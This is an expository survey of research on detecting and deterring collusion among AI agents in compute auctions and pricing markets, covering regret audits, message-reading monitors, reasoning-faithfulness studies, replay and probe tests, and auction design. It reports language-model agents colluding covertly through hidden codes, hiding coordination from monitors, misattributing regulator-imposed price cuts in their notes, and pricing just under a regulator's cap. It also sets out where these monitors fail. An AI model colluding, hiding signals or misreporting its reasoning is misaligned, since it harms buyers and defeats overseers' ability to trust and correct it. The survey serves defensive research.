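An audit of an agent whose limit is unknown can build on a technique that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos developed in 2015 for advertising auctions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that an analyst who has all the bids and knows the auction's rules can work out what a bidder would have won and paid with any other bid. The analyst calculates the bidder's regret for each possible limit and takes the limit with the lowest regret as the best estimate. Nisan and Noti (2017) refined the technique and found that it predicted the behaviour of human subjects in several experiments better than classical models did. Both techniques estimate a limit, but that doesn't establish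 that an audit based on them would catch a ring.

A colluding seller passes an audit by appearing to have a higher cost, and a buyer would do so by appearing to have a lower limit. Suppose a buyer's agent has a limit of $4.00 in a first-price auction, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $4.00. A bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/4, so the agent's average profit is (4 − *b*)*b*/4. Its best bid is $2.00, which earns $1.00 on average. If it bids $1.00 to help a ring, it earns $0.75 on average, so its regret is $0.25. But $1.00 is the best bid for an agent with a limit of $2.00, so an auditor who believes that is the agent's limit finds no regret.

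An outside price can rule out the false limit, as in the earlier two-bidder example. If the agent rents the same kind of chip elsewhere for $3.00 whenever it loses the auction, its limit is at least $3.00 and its regret for bidding $1.00 is at least 6 cents. If it can always rent at that price, its limit in the auction is also at most $3.00, so the auditor knows the limit almost exactly.

Similarly, if the provider that charges $3.00 rents out the same idle chips elsewhere for $1.50, its cost is at most $1.50 and its regret is at least 6 cents. Both comparisons work only if the two rentals match closely.

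The buyer's version has a practical advantage because the operator of a sealed-bid auction already has every bid, so it can calculate what an alternative bid would have achieved without asking agents to bid at random. The operator still has to choose the best replacement rule and measure its gain on different rounds, because using the same rounds for both exaggerates regret. Xu and colleagues chose the rule on half the data and tested it on the other half.

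The auditor must also assume that the buyer's limit is stable. That may be reasonable for an advertiser buying clicks, but a laboratory's limit for GPU-hours can rise sharply as a deadline approaches. If the auditor accepted a different limit for every bid, it would return to the formula of Guerre and colleagues, which assumes competition and computes a limit that explains each bid.

### Monitors attached to pricing software

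An audit takes place after the damage is done. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) propose requiring firms to run their pricing software inside a monitor they call a pricing wrapper. The software recommends a price, and the monitor decides whether to use it.

The monitor records the firm's costs, prices and profits and the software's recommendations. It sometimes tries other prices to learn what they would earn. If replacing one price with another would have raised profit at a given cost, the monitor shifts towards the better price. If the software's recommendations earn more than any fixed rule that sets one price for each cost, the monitor follows them most of the time. In the example with demand of 4 − *p* and a cost of $1.00, the monitor would gradually override software that kept recommending $3.00, because it would find that $2.50 earns more.

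If every firm's software has such a monitor, prices approach an equilibrium of a market where the firms meet only once, so firms can't sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing each other over time. The regulator doesn't have to understand or approve the software, and a firm whose software already prices well loses almost nothing in the long run.

The guarantee holds in the long run, but Chassang and Ortner don't establish how long that would be in a realistic market. The monitor also needs to know the firm's cost. A firm that entered its cost as $2.00 instead of $1.00 could keep charging $3.00, so a regulator would have to check costs here too.

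### Bad pricing is not collusion

A seller can have high regret just because it is bad at setting prices. Hartline gives the example of a seller that posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good one. Its record can look the same as if it had deliberately kept its price high so that rivals would raise theirs. He therefore treats low regret as a definition of competitive behaviour, and accepts that a seller can fail to meet it without having colluded.

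Hartline and colleagues argue that banning high regret would do little harm, because good pricing algorithms are easy to get and a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a bad one. This argument is more convincing for specialised pricing software than for language models. In the bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew both sides' limits still got less than half of the gain. Agents that miss out on so much of the gain could fail a regret test without colluding.

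Competent firms may also give up profit today for profit later. Chassang and Ortner mention firms that charge less to build market share or gain experience, and firms that charge more because a backlog would raise their later costs. A new GPU provider renting chips cheaply to attract customers would show regret round after round, although its customers would benefit. Chassang and Ortner have no general method for allowing such reasons without also allowing the rewards and punishments that sustain collusion.

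A failed audit would be weak evidence in an American court because tacit collusion alone is not illegal there. In *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), the economist Mallesh Pai says that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator can hardly object that prices "feel wrong". A private marketplace could avoid this problem by making low regret a condition of trading, as long as it told the agents' principals in advance.

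Passing the audit doesn't prove innocence either. Xu and colleagues found that correlated bidding need not raise regret above that of an honest but noisy market. The audit also covers only what the software did in the recorded rounds. If a program tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to collude, and the result is to compete, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method based on the record alone can reliably estimate such a program's average regret across both outcomes of the toss. An auditor would have to inspect the software to detect the coin toss.

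## What do agents' messages and internal states reveal?

Trading agents can leave far more evidence of collusion than human builders who rig bids, where an investigator usually has to hope for a confession or a wiretap. A market can log every message the agents exchange, and the companies that run them can keep the agents' private notes and written reasoning. An investigator can also rerun a past decision with one sentence changed, and can sometimes read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

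Reruns are especially useful when limits are hidden, because an investigator can keep an agent's limit the same while changing something else in its prompt (the text the model receives before it acts). If the bid changes, a different limit can't be the reason.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Messages | The market's message log |
| Notes and written reasoning | Records from whoever runs the agent |
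| Reruns | The agent's full recorded input and the same version of its model |
| Activations | Access to the running model, not just to its output |

### Judges that read messages

The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads the messages and scores them for collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model's scores with what the agents did. The agents were teammates rather than traders. In one task, they divided software jobs among themselves and had instructions to maximise the team's total reward. The researchers gave two members a private channel but did not suggest using it against the others.

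The judge, GPT-5.4, scored the messages from 0 to 5. To measure actions, the researchers calculated how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its missed earnings were lower than its teammates'.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the judge's score rose by a point or more in only 2. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as hidden collusion, in which the pair gains while its messages look ordinary. When they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, each measure rose in 15 of the 19 models.

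The evidence for hidden collusion is weaker than those percentages make it seem, because about half the models would show a rise by chance even if the private channel made no difference. Advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true rise may have been zero. The judge's score rose by 0.51 on average (0.35 to 0.71), so the channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote than on what they did.

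GPT-4.1 mini is the best example of a hidden gain. Over 50 paired runs, its advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), while the judge's score rose by only 0.13. But the researchers chose this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect.

Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose actions that didn't favour the pair, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A market that punished agents based only on the judge's score would punish some that had harmed nobody.

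Human readers don't fully agree on what counts as collusion either. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts. On whether collusion had occurred, the judge's ranking matched the human consensus about as well as a single person's did (0.63 against 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings). The three people agreed less with one another on whether agents had planned to deceive or manipulate others.

A monitor that reads messages can still reduce collusion if it acts on what it finds. In another test, the researchers told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to favour themselves, and a monitor posted any private coordination it found on the team's public board. The pairs' average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

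Nakamura and colleagues did not test agents that had learned to avoid the monitor. Some agents would probably try to avoid it, like the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment that kept signalling under announced oversight.

### Do agents write down their strategy?

An agent's notes might reveal a plan that its messages leave out. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Anto and Vazquez tested this with two sellers under a simulated regulator. The regulator either only logged prices, asked for one revision or vetoed prices. The researchers compared the agent's private notes, its public justification and a structured flag in which it disclosed its own conduct.

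The flag was the clearest of the three, but none reliably showed an agent's strategy. The public justification sometimes left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and in other cases the notes didn't make the strategy clear either. Anto and Vazquez explain that an agent writes each text for its own purposes, not to inform an auditor.

The three models reacted differently to oversight. GPT-5.4 mini priced just below the regulator's cap, so its prices stayed above the competitive level under every kind of intervention. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but it described the change in its notes as its own discovery about the market, so an auditor who read them could conclude that the regulator had done nothing.

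In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) asked whether models that collude more also describe their reasoning less accurately. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds per run in simulated markets. They extracted the causes each model named, such as "my rival's price affects my sales", and compared them with the relationships in the recorded data. The table shows six of the nine models in markets with two sellers. A collusion score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

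| Model | Collusion score | Match between stated and observed causes (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

Across all nine models, the two scores were not significantly correlated (rank correlation −0.30, *p* = 0.43). An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent with accurate reasoning is competing, as GPT-5 shows.

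Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning can't serve as a safeguard on its own, but their results suggest it could catch some collusion. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about cooperating, it also priced cooperatively, so an auditor could have spotted its collusion by reading its reasoning. Mistral 7B, however, earned slightly more than the competitive level without using any cooperative language. The study compared models with one another and didn't measure how many colluding agents a monitor would catch.

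An agent's notes can overstate what it will do. In the experiments reported in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. An investigator who took those notes as proof of a threat would overestimate how firmly the agents could hold a price.

Written reasoning may also become less informative once developers act on it. According to earlier work cited in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), monitoring this reasoning becomes fragile when training puts pressure on what a model writes. For example, if a developer penalised every mention of a rival's price, the agent might stop mentioning the price but keep using it.

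### Rewording a message and rerunning the decision

Two agents with a private code can exchange messages that look innocent to everyone else. If the coded messages are as common and as varied as ordinary ones, no monitor can detect the code by reading them. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, preprint, October 2026) therefore tests how the recipient reacts.

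The test rewords a logged message without changing its meaning, then reruns the recipient's decision many times with each version. An ordinary reader should act the same way in both cases, but a partner that relies on a code hidden in the wording should act differently. For comparison, the test replaces the partner with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions or notes.

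The test sorts each reply into an action *a*, which is to lower, hold, raise or withdraw the asking price. If *p*(*a*) is the share of replies with that action under the original wording and *q*(*a*) the share under the new wording, the distance between them is

½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). The measure is the partner's average distance minus the outsider's, after subtracting the differences that arise by chance when the same agent answers the same prompt twice.

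Suppose the partner holds its price in 80% of replies to the original message and 30% of replies to the reworded one, and lowers it in the rest. The partner's distance is then 0.50. If the outsider holds its price in 60% of replies to the original and 55% of replies to the reworded one, its distance is 0.05, so the measure is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 before the correction for chance.

Denamganaï used Agrawal and colleagues' double auction with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The experiment included ten markets of each of five kinds. Two ordinary monitors based on Claude Haiku 5.5 also judged each market, one reading only the speaker's messages and the other reading every seller's.

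| Kind of market | Partner's reaction minus outsider's (95% interval) | Flagged by the monitor reading the speaker | Flagged by the monitor reading all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, speaker states its plan openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
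| Shared reward and private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Private code and a stated plan | 0.48 when they agree, 0.53 when they conflict | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The measure clearly separates markets with a code from those without one, but neither monitor does. The monitor that read only the speaker flagged none of the 50 markets, and the one that read all the sellers flagged markets with only a code less often than it flagged honest markets.

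Some of the nine flags on honest markets may be correct. Denamganaï counts these markets as free of collusion because nobody had told the sellers to collude, but the sellers talked openly about price floors, which a competition authority might also treat as collusion. The monitor failed more clearly in the other markets, where it never identified the two sellers that had a private agreement.

The replay test requires the recipient's logged prompts and a working copy of its model, but not access to the model's internals or the key to the code. It also requires that rerunning an unchanged prompt reproduce the original behaviour. In this experiment, the most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of cases in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones.

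The test misses collusion that doesn't depend on wording. If two agents collude through a shared reward and send neutral messages, both react normally to the rewording. A code based on a message's meaning rather than its phrasing would also survive the rewording. If every copy of a model already understood a convention, the outsider would react too, and the difference would shrink.

Denamganaï did not test agents that expect to be replayed. The researcher supplied the code and a script wrote the speaker's messages, so the result shows that the test can catch a partner following a code, but not that trading agents would invent one. All the sellers had the same cost, so the experiment didn't show how the test performs when sellers' limits differ.

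### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

An investigator can also change an action instead of a message. A cartel survives only if cheating is unprofitable, so Tran and Yu copy a running market, make one seller in the copy cut its price for a single round, and compare the rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. When both sellers charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63 in the copy, the rival's response is 1 if it matches the cut in the next round and 0 if it ignores the cut.

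Honest competitors also respond a little to price cuts. In this market, a seller that only maximises its current profit has a response of 0.29 to 0.44. Q-learning algorithms, which earlier researchers had found to punish price cuts, had a response of 1.3.

Tran and Yu trained a small language model once against a rival that copied its last price and once against a rival that kept undercutting it. They paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about the monopoly price and earned nearly the same profit, so prices and profits alone would not have revealed how differently the agents responded to a price cut. The agent from the first kind of training ignored a cut completely, while the agent from the second matched it in full. The second kind of training produced agents that made cheating unprofitable in only four of nine runs, and only against large cuts.

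Of the nine language models tested without such training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full on average, although prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of its eight sessions. Fish and colleagues had found a far weaker reaction in GPT-4 agents, but they inferred it from ordinary play, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

In an auction, an investigator could make agent A bid higher in a copy of the market and see whether B retaliates. B's limit would be the same in both versions. However, the copy must cover the whole market, including every agent's history and notes. Language models also answer partly at random, so two copies can diverge without any intervention. When Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, unaltered copies gave the same answer 94% to 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's commercial interface, the copies matched only 23% to 45% of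 the time, so an investigator would need many more reruns to distinguish the intervention's effect from random variation.

The method misses high prices that nobody enforces. In the study, most of the untrained models that reached cartel-like prices did so by following crude rules that ignored the market. Tran and Yu did not test agents that try to recognise the copy, and Lee and Park warn that such probes may fail once agents detect them.

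### Reading activations

Some systems let agents pass activations to each other instead of writing messages. This saves time, but an ordinary message log won't contain what they exchanged. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for these exchanges and tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders secretly coordinated to bid low.

The monitor first checks whether the activations look unusual compared with those from ordinary communication. It then checks whether they lowered the recipient's bid, by comparing that bid with one from a matched run without the suspicious input. Finally, it looks for internal features that rarely or never appear in ordinary communication. Each later check counts only if the case passed the previous one. The monitor needs examples of honest communication but none of collusion.

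Kaur and colleagues report the monitor's accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen colluding case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor averaged 0.993 when both agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones.

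Even with a high AUROC, most accusations can be wrong if collusion is rare, as with shill bids. Suppose the scores of honest and colluding cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the market sets its threshold to flag 5% of honest cases. If 1% of 10,000 cases involve collusion, the two results would mean the following.

| AUROC | Colluding cases caught, out of 100 | Honest cases flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
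|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 97 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.854 | 44 | 495 | 8% |

The monitor also got much of its accuracy from comparing bids rather than from reading activations. In tests with 25 to 100 bidders, the first step alone scored between 0.5 and 0.67, while the comparison with a matched run scored a perfect 1 every time. A market would need a matched run for each suspicious decision, and a replay test requires much the same access. Some of these scores rest on very few cases.

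The four models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Kaur and colleagues prepared one fixed attack in advance and told the recipient that a private signal was coming. They didn't test agents that changed their signals to evade the monitor. The averages of 0.993 and 0.854 also count cases of open collusion in text as successes, so they don't isolate how well the monitor finds hidden exchanges.

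Rose and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of collusion in each agent's activations, and combined the results across a group. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested them on a card game with covert signalling. The best way of combining the probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts after seeing a few examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. However, no single way of combining the probes was best everywhere, so an investigator who had to choose one in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

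The probes carried over only partly to agents that had started colluding without instructions. This kind of collusion may look different inside the model from collusion an agent is told to carry out. In one such environment, built by other researchers, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a message monitor would have missed nearly all of them.

Rose and colleagues cite a later study that comes closer to testing adaptation. When colluding agents knew someone was monitoring them, the probes still mostly ranked them above honest agents, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. This can happen if every agent's score falls by a similar amount. A market that had set its threshold before the agents learned of the monitor would then miss many colluding agents, even though the AUROC had barely changed.

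## Which market rules leave less to gain from collusion and fake bids?

A market operator that can't catch every dishonest agent can still choose rules that make dishonesty less profitable. The rules also determine what the operator has to look for. In a sealed second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a provider can raise its revenue with a shill bid just below the highest real bid. In a sealed first-price auction, the same shill bid changes nothing because the winner pays its own bid. But honest bidders in a first-price auction bid less than the item is worth to them, which makes it harder to tell whether a low bid is dishonest.

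### Auctions in which a shill bid does not pay

Komo and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. An auction is strongly shill-proof if the seller can't profit from a shill bid even when it knows every bidder's limit. It is weakly shill-proof if a seller that knows only the distribution of limits and what it has seen during the auction can't expect to profit from one. Their results cover the sale of one item to bidders whose limits are drawn independently from the same distribution.

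A descending, or Dutch, auction gives the strong protection. The price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Suppose agent A, whose limit is $3.00, plans to accept at $2.00. If the provider's fake bidder accepts at $2.50, the sale is over and the provider has bought its own GPU-hour. Knowing A's limit doesn't help the provider, because any fake bid made before A accepts ends the auction. Komo and colleagues prove that, among auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and let every bidder see what the others do, only the Dutch auction is strongly shill-proof.

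An ascending auction is only weakly protected against fake bids by the provider, and only if it opens at the right price. Suppose bidders' limits are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $4.00, and an unsold hour is worth nothing to the provider. The most profitable opening price is then $2.00. If one real bidder remains at $2.60, a fake bid that pushes the price to $2.70 has a 7% chance of losing the sale, so the provider's average revenue falls from $2.60 to about $2.51. But if the provider had opened at $1.00 and found one willing bidder, pushing the price to $2.00 would succeed two times in three and bring in $1.33 on average instead of $1.00, so opening too low gives the provider a reason to cheat.

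The weak protection also needs a regular distribution, which roughly means that learning a bidder will pay more than the current price never makes a much higher price attractive to the provider. A compute market could easily break this condition. Suppose most buyers are hobbyists with limits near $1.00 and a few are laboratories with limits near $3.00. Once the price passes $1.10, the provider knows the bidder is a laboratory and has a strong incentive to bid against it. A chip shortage also breaks the independence assumption, because B's willingness to pay $2.80 then suggests that A will pay more too.

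A provider might want a single round of sealed bids, truthful bidding and weak protection against shills. Komo and colleagues prove that a revenue-maximising auction can have any two of these but not all three.

| Auction, with the best reserve price | Single round | Truthful | Weakly shill-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

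The proof works by narrowing down what A's payment can depend on. It can't depend on bids that arrive after A's, because the seller could raise it with fake ones, or on A's own bid, because A would then have a reason to misstate its limit. That leaves only the bids that arrived before A's. But if those alone set the price, A should claim the highest possible limit whenever it is willing to pay that price, since this guarantees a win at no extra cost. A could then win the item when a later bidder would have paid more, which a revenue-maximising auction can't allow. The argument assumes that the seller sees sealed bids as they arrive, even though the bidders don't.

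An operator can shorten an ascending auction and keep its weak protection against shill bids. The operator raises the price in steps up to a chosen level, then asks the remaining bidders for sealed bids and charges the winner the second-highest bid. A shill bid in the sealed round is risky if few bidders have limits far above that level. For some distributions of limits, this version needs only a tiny fraction of the usual number of steps.

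A marketplace may care more about selling every hour to whoever values it most than about the provider's revenue. Komo and colleagues point to the Honolulu-Sydney fish auction for that goal. The price starts at an intermediate level, rises if somebody bids and falls if nobody does. They prove that an auction that always sells to the highest-value bidder needs such a descending phase at low prices to be weakly shill-proof across all regular distributions. The format may also suit compute, because idle GPU-hours, like fish, lose their value quickly.

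### Fake bidders who never bid

All these results assume that the seller can influence the others only by bidding. But in a first-price auction, a bidder's best bid also depends on how many rivals it thinks it has. In the textbook case, A bids $2.00 against two rivals. If the provider registers three extra accounts and A counts five rivals, A bids five-sixths of its limit, or $2.50. The extra accounts don't have to bid, so a search for suspicious bids would miss them.

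Komo and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Zeng that if a seller can overstate the competition, a posted price is the only rule it can't manipulate. Overstating the competition doesn't help the seller in a second-price auction, because A should bid its limit however many rivals it has, but the seller can still use ordinary shill bids.

Repeated sales may give a seller another reason to fake bids, since a high price in one auction can attract attention to the next. Komo and colleagues doubt that any rule could remove this motive in general. The risk is probably greater when buyers use software that learns from past prices. A fake acceptance at $2.50 in a descending auction loses the seller one hour's rent, but it might teach A's algorithm to accept earlier next time.

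### Auctioneers who misreport bids

A seller that runs its own auction may not need a fake bidder to raise the price. After a sealed second-price auction, it can tell A that the second-highest bid was $2.99 when it was $2.80. Economists call an auction credible if an auctioneer that wants revenue has no reason to lie to bidders about what the others did. According to Komo and colleagues, every revenue-maximising auction that is strongly shill-proof is also credible, and every credible one is weakly shill-proof. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so it has less need to trust the seller. This is one reason Trivedi and colleagues favour that format for auctions of prompts.

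Cryptography can make some lies detectable. In a simple scheme, each agent computes a short code from its bid and a long random number, then publishes the code. This code, called a commitment, hides the bid but prevents the agent from changing it later. Once all the codes are public, the agents reveal their bids and random numbers. Anyone can then recompute the codes to check the bids, so the provider can no longer falsely claim that B bid $2.99.

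The provider could still publish codes for several fake bids, wait for the real bids and reveal only the fake one that helps it most. A deposit that bidders forfeit if they don't reveal would make this expensive. If the provider must reveal every fake bid, one it chose before seeing the real bids works no better than a secret reserve price. Komo and colleagues cite several designs that use cryptography to get around the limits on credible auctions, including a truthful two-round design by Ferreira and Weinberg (2020).

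Revealing all the bids in a truthful auction exposes the bidders' hidden limits. A's bid is its limit, so every rival and provider learns that A would have paid up to $3.00. They can use this the next time they negotiate with A, and a ring can use the revealed bids to check that its members bid as agreed.

### Rules that resist false names

A rule is false-name-proof if no trader can gain by using extra identities. Yokoo and colleagues' impossibility result means that such a rule must sometimes fail to give items to the traders who value them most. In their earlier example, a buyer values each of two GPUs at $7, and a rival values the pair at $12. The buyer saves $2 by bidding for each GPU under a different name.

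The operator can stop this by selling the two GPUs only as a pair, in a second-price auction. An extra name is then just another bid for the same pair, which can't lower the price. But if the two $7 bids come from two buyers who need one GPU each, the GPUs would be worth $14 to them together. Neither will pay more than $7 for the pair, so the rival wins and the GPUs produce only $12 of value. The sale produces $2 less value than it could have because the operator can't tell two buyers from one buyer with two names.

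A posted price also removes most of the gain, since a buyer pays the same under one name as under two. Extra names still help if chips are scarce and the operator picks buyers at random, because each name is another chance to be picked. Data doesn't have this problem, because the seller can copy it for everyone who pays.

Posted prices also help against rings. Kudva and colleagues note that a posted price is collusion-proof if supply is unlimited, but not if it is finite. In that case, ring members who don't want the item at that price can still enter the draw and pass what they win to a partner. A ring that buys data can more simply buy one copy and share it. No pricing rule prevents that, so the seller would need a licence that forbids sharing and some way to trace copies.

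### Do rings prefer second-price auctions?

The classical view is that bidding rings are more stable in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. In a second-price auction, a member can't gain by outbidding a partner that still bids its full limit. In a first-price auction, the partner has to bid low for the ring to gain, so a member can profit by outbidding it. Trivedi and colleagues and Kudva and colleagues both cite Marc Robinson's 1985 paper *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* on the weakness of truthful auctions against rings.

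Learning algorithms produced the opposite ranking in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*. Banchio and Skrzypacz had two Q-learning bidders, each with a limit of 1, compete in a million auctions, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times. On average, the seller ended up with 0.95 in second-price auctions, which is the competitive result, and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

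The difference comes from what a winning algorithm learns. Suppose both algorithms bid 0.20 and share the wins, until one tries a higher bid and starts winning every time. In a first-price auction, the winner learns that it would earn more by bidding one step above its rival, so it lowers its bid. The loser tries other bids, and the next bid they both settle on tends to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, so it gains nothing by lowering its own, and the bids climb to 0.95.

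Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. When they started both algorithms at 0.40, bids returned to the competitive level in second-price auctions but stayed low in first-price auctions. Allowing only small changes in bids made little difference. But when they added an artificial push towards low bids, the algorithms bid below the competitive level in both formats. The theory of repeated games would not have predicted the original result. In that theory, tacit collusion is about equally easy in both formats if bidders see all the bids, and taking turns winning is easier to sustain in second-price auctions if they see only who won.

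The operator of a first-price auction can also give bidders more information after each round. When Google moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019, it began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. An algorithm can use this information to calculate what every possible bid would have earned. Suppose both bidders have moved from 0.30 to 0.40. An algorithm that learns only from its own results still estimates that 0.30 is more profitable and drifts back, whereas one that is told its rival bid 0.40 can calculate that 0.30 would now lose. In 500 simulations with algorithms that used the information, bids rose almost to the competitive level.

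The same announcement could help a deliberate ring, because it shows members when somebody has broken the agreement. A language model with notes could use that information to punish a rival, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's algorithms couldn't, because they kept no record of past rounds.

Later work supports only part of the result. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (current version March 2026), Pranjal Rawat simulated three kinds of bidding software and varied many settings at once.

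| Bidding software | Format that earned the seller more |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed and equal limits | Neither, to any notable extent |
| Q-learning, related limits | Second-price, by a small margin |
| Contextual bandits, which adjust bids to the features of each sale | Second-price |
| Budget pacing, which scales bids to make a fixed budget last | First-price |

The first row is the closest to Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, but it doesn't reproduce their large gap. It averages over many settings, so the gap may still exist under the conditions they chose. Rawat deliberately doesn't investigate why each kind of software bids low. He also warns that budget pacing can look like collusion in the data, although the agent may only be saving money for later auctions.

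The number of bidders mattered more than the auction format in most of these experiments. Moving from the low to the high number of bidders tested changed revenue by about 11% of its average with simple Q-learning and 29% with one of the contextual bandits. With budget pacing, budget size mattered most.

Rawat cites a proof by Douglas and colleagues (2024) that bandit algorithms always converge to collusive outcomes in repeated games if they never choose at random, and that continued random experimentation prevents this. The protection doesn't seem to extend to Q-learning. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders bid low in most of 100 million first-price auctions, even though they never stopped experimenting.

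Robinson's argument is about rings that have agreed who should win. Such a ring benefits from a format in which no member is tempted to cheat. The simulations are about algorithms that have no agreement and adjust to the profits from each round. If agents can message and pay each other, Robinson's argument probably matters more. If they are simple learners with no contact, the operator should first find out which algorithms they use, because advice that suits one kind can be wrong for another.

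### An auction that uses a guess about who is colluding

Kudva and colleagues try to protect a market from colluding bidders without first proving that they collude. Their auction sells *r* identical items to bidders who each want one. It starts from a classifier's guess about which bidders are colluding, then takes four steps.

1. It sets one price, using only bids from bidders labelled honest.
2. It offers the items at that price to the bidders labelled honest, and draws lots if too many accept.
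3. It offers whatever is left, at the same price, to the bidders labelled as colluders, again drawing lots if necessary.
4. Every winner pays the same price.

The first step is the difficult one, because an honest bidder that could lower the price with its own bid and still win would no longer bid truthfully. The algorithm therefore reads the honest bids from the lowest upwards and always sets the price at least as high as any bid it has used, so nobody whose bid helped to set the price can buy at it. Suppose two GPU-hours are for sale and the honest bids are $3.00, $2.80, $2.10 and $1.90. The algorithm reads the lower two and combines them with information about the distribution of limits. It can then stop and set a price of, say, $2.50, or it can read the $2.80 bid as well, in which case the price must be at least $2.80 and that bidder can't win.

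If the classifier labels every bidder correctly, truthful bidding is the best choice for everyone, including colluders, whose bids don't affect the price and who get only what is left over. If some labels are wrong, truthful bidding is still best for honest bidders. If the classifier correctly identifies more than *r* honest bidders, the price can't fall below the (*r* + 1)th highest of their bids. If it labels nobody a colluder, the auction becomes an ordinary VCG auction, in which winners here pay the highest losing bid.

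Classifier errors have unequal costs. Kudva and colleagues compare the result with an auction in which the missed colluders are absent and everyone else bids truthfully. The total value of the items to their winners falls below that benchmark by at most

number of wrongly accused bidders × expected value of max(0, *h* − *s*),

where *h* is the highest limit among the wrongly accused and *s* is the (*r* + 1)th highest among the correctly identified honest bidders. The loss grows with every false accusation, while missed colluders add no term of their own. An operator should therefore set the classifier to accuse sparingly.

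In simulations with 110 bidders, 10 items and 90% of the bidders in a ring, revenue in a VCG auction fell to 49% of its honest level when limits were evenly spread, and to 39% when a few limits were much higher than the rest. With a perfect classifier, the new auction kept at least 93% of honest revenue in the first case and at least 80% in the second.

Kudva and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a coin toss. They looked at revenue, total value and the value that went to honest bidders, and took the worst of the three over all levels of collusion.

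| Rule | Worst result, limits evenly spread | Worst result, a few very high limits |
|---|---|---|
| New auction with a coin toss | 80% | 57% |
| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Posted price | 24% | 38% |

A coin toss provides no information about collusion, so much of the protection must come from the pricing rule. With 110 bidders for 10 items, even half of the honest bidders may be enough to set a sensible price.

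The design assumes that limits are drawn independently from a distribution the auctioneer knows, and it covers only a single sale. In a market that runs every minute, a bidder labelled as a colluder would want to return under a new name, so the rule depends on knowing who is behind each agent.

### Results for markets between agents

The textbook guarantees also depend on whether the operator can compute the best allocation. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI agents that buy services with shared capacity limits. Some limits are nested, like a rack's limit inside a data centre's. Others cross, for example when one machine limits services 1 and 2 together and another limits services 2 and 3. With nested limits, the operator can find the best allocation by repeatedly serving the most valuable request that still fits. With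 crossing limits and high demand, this rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds.

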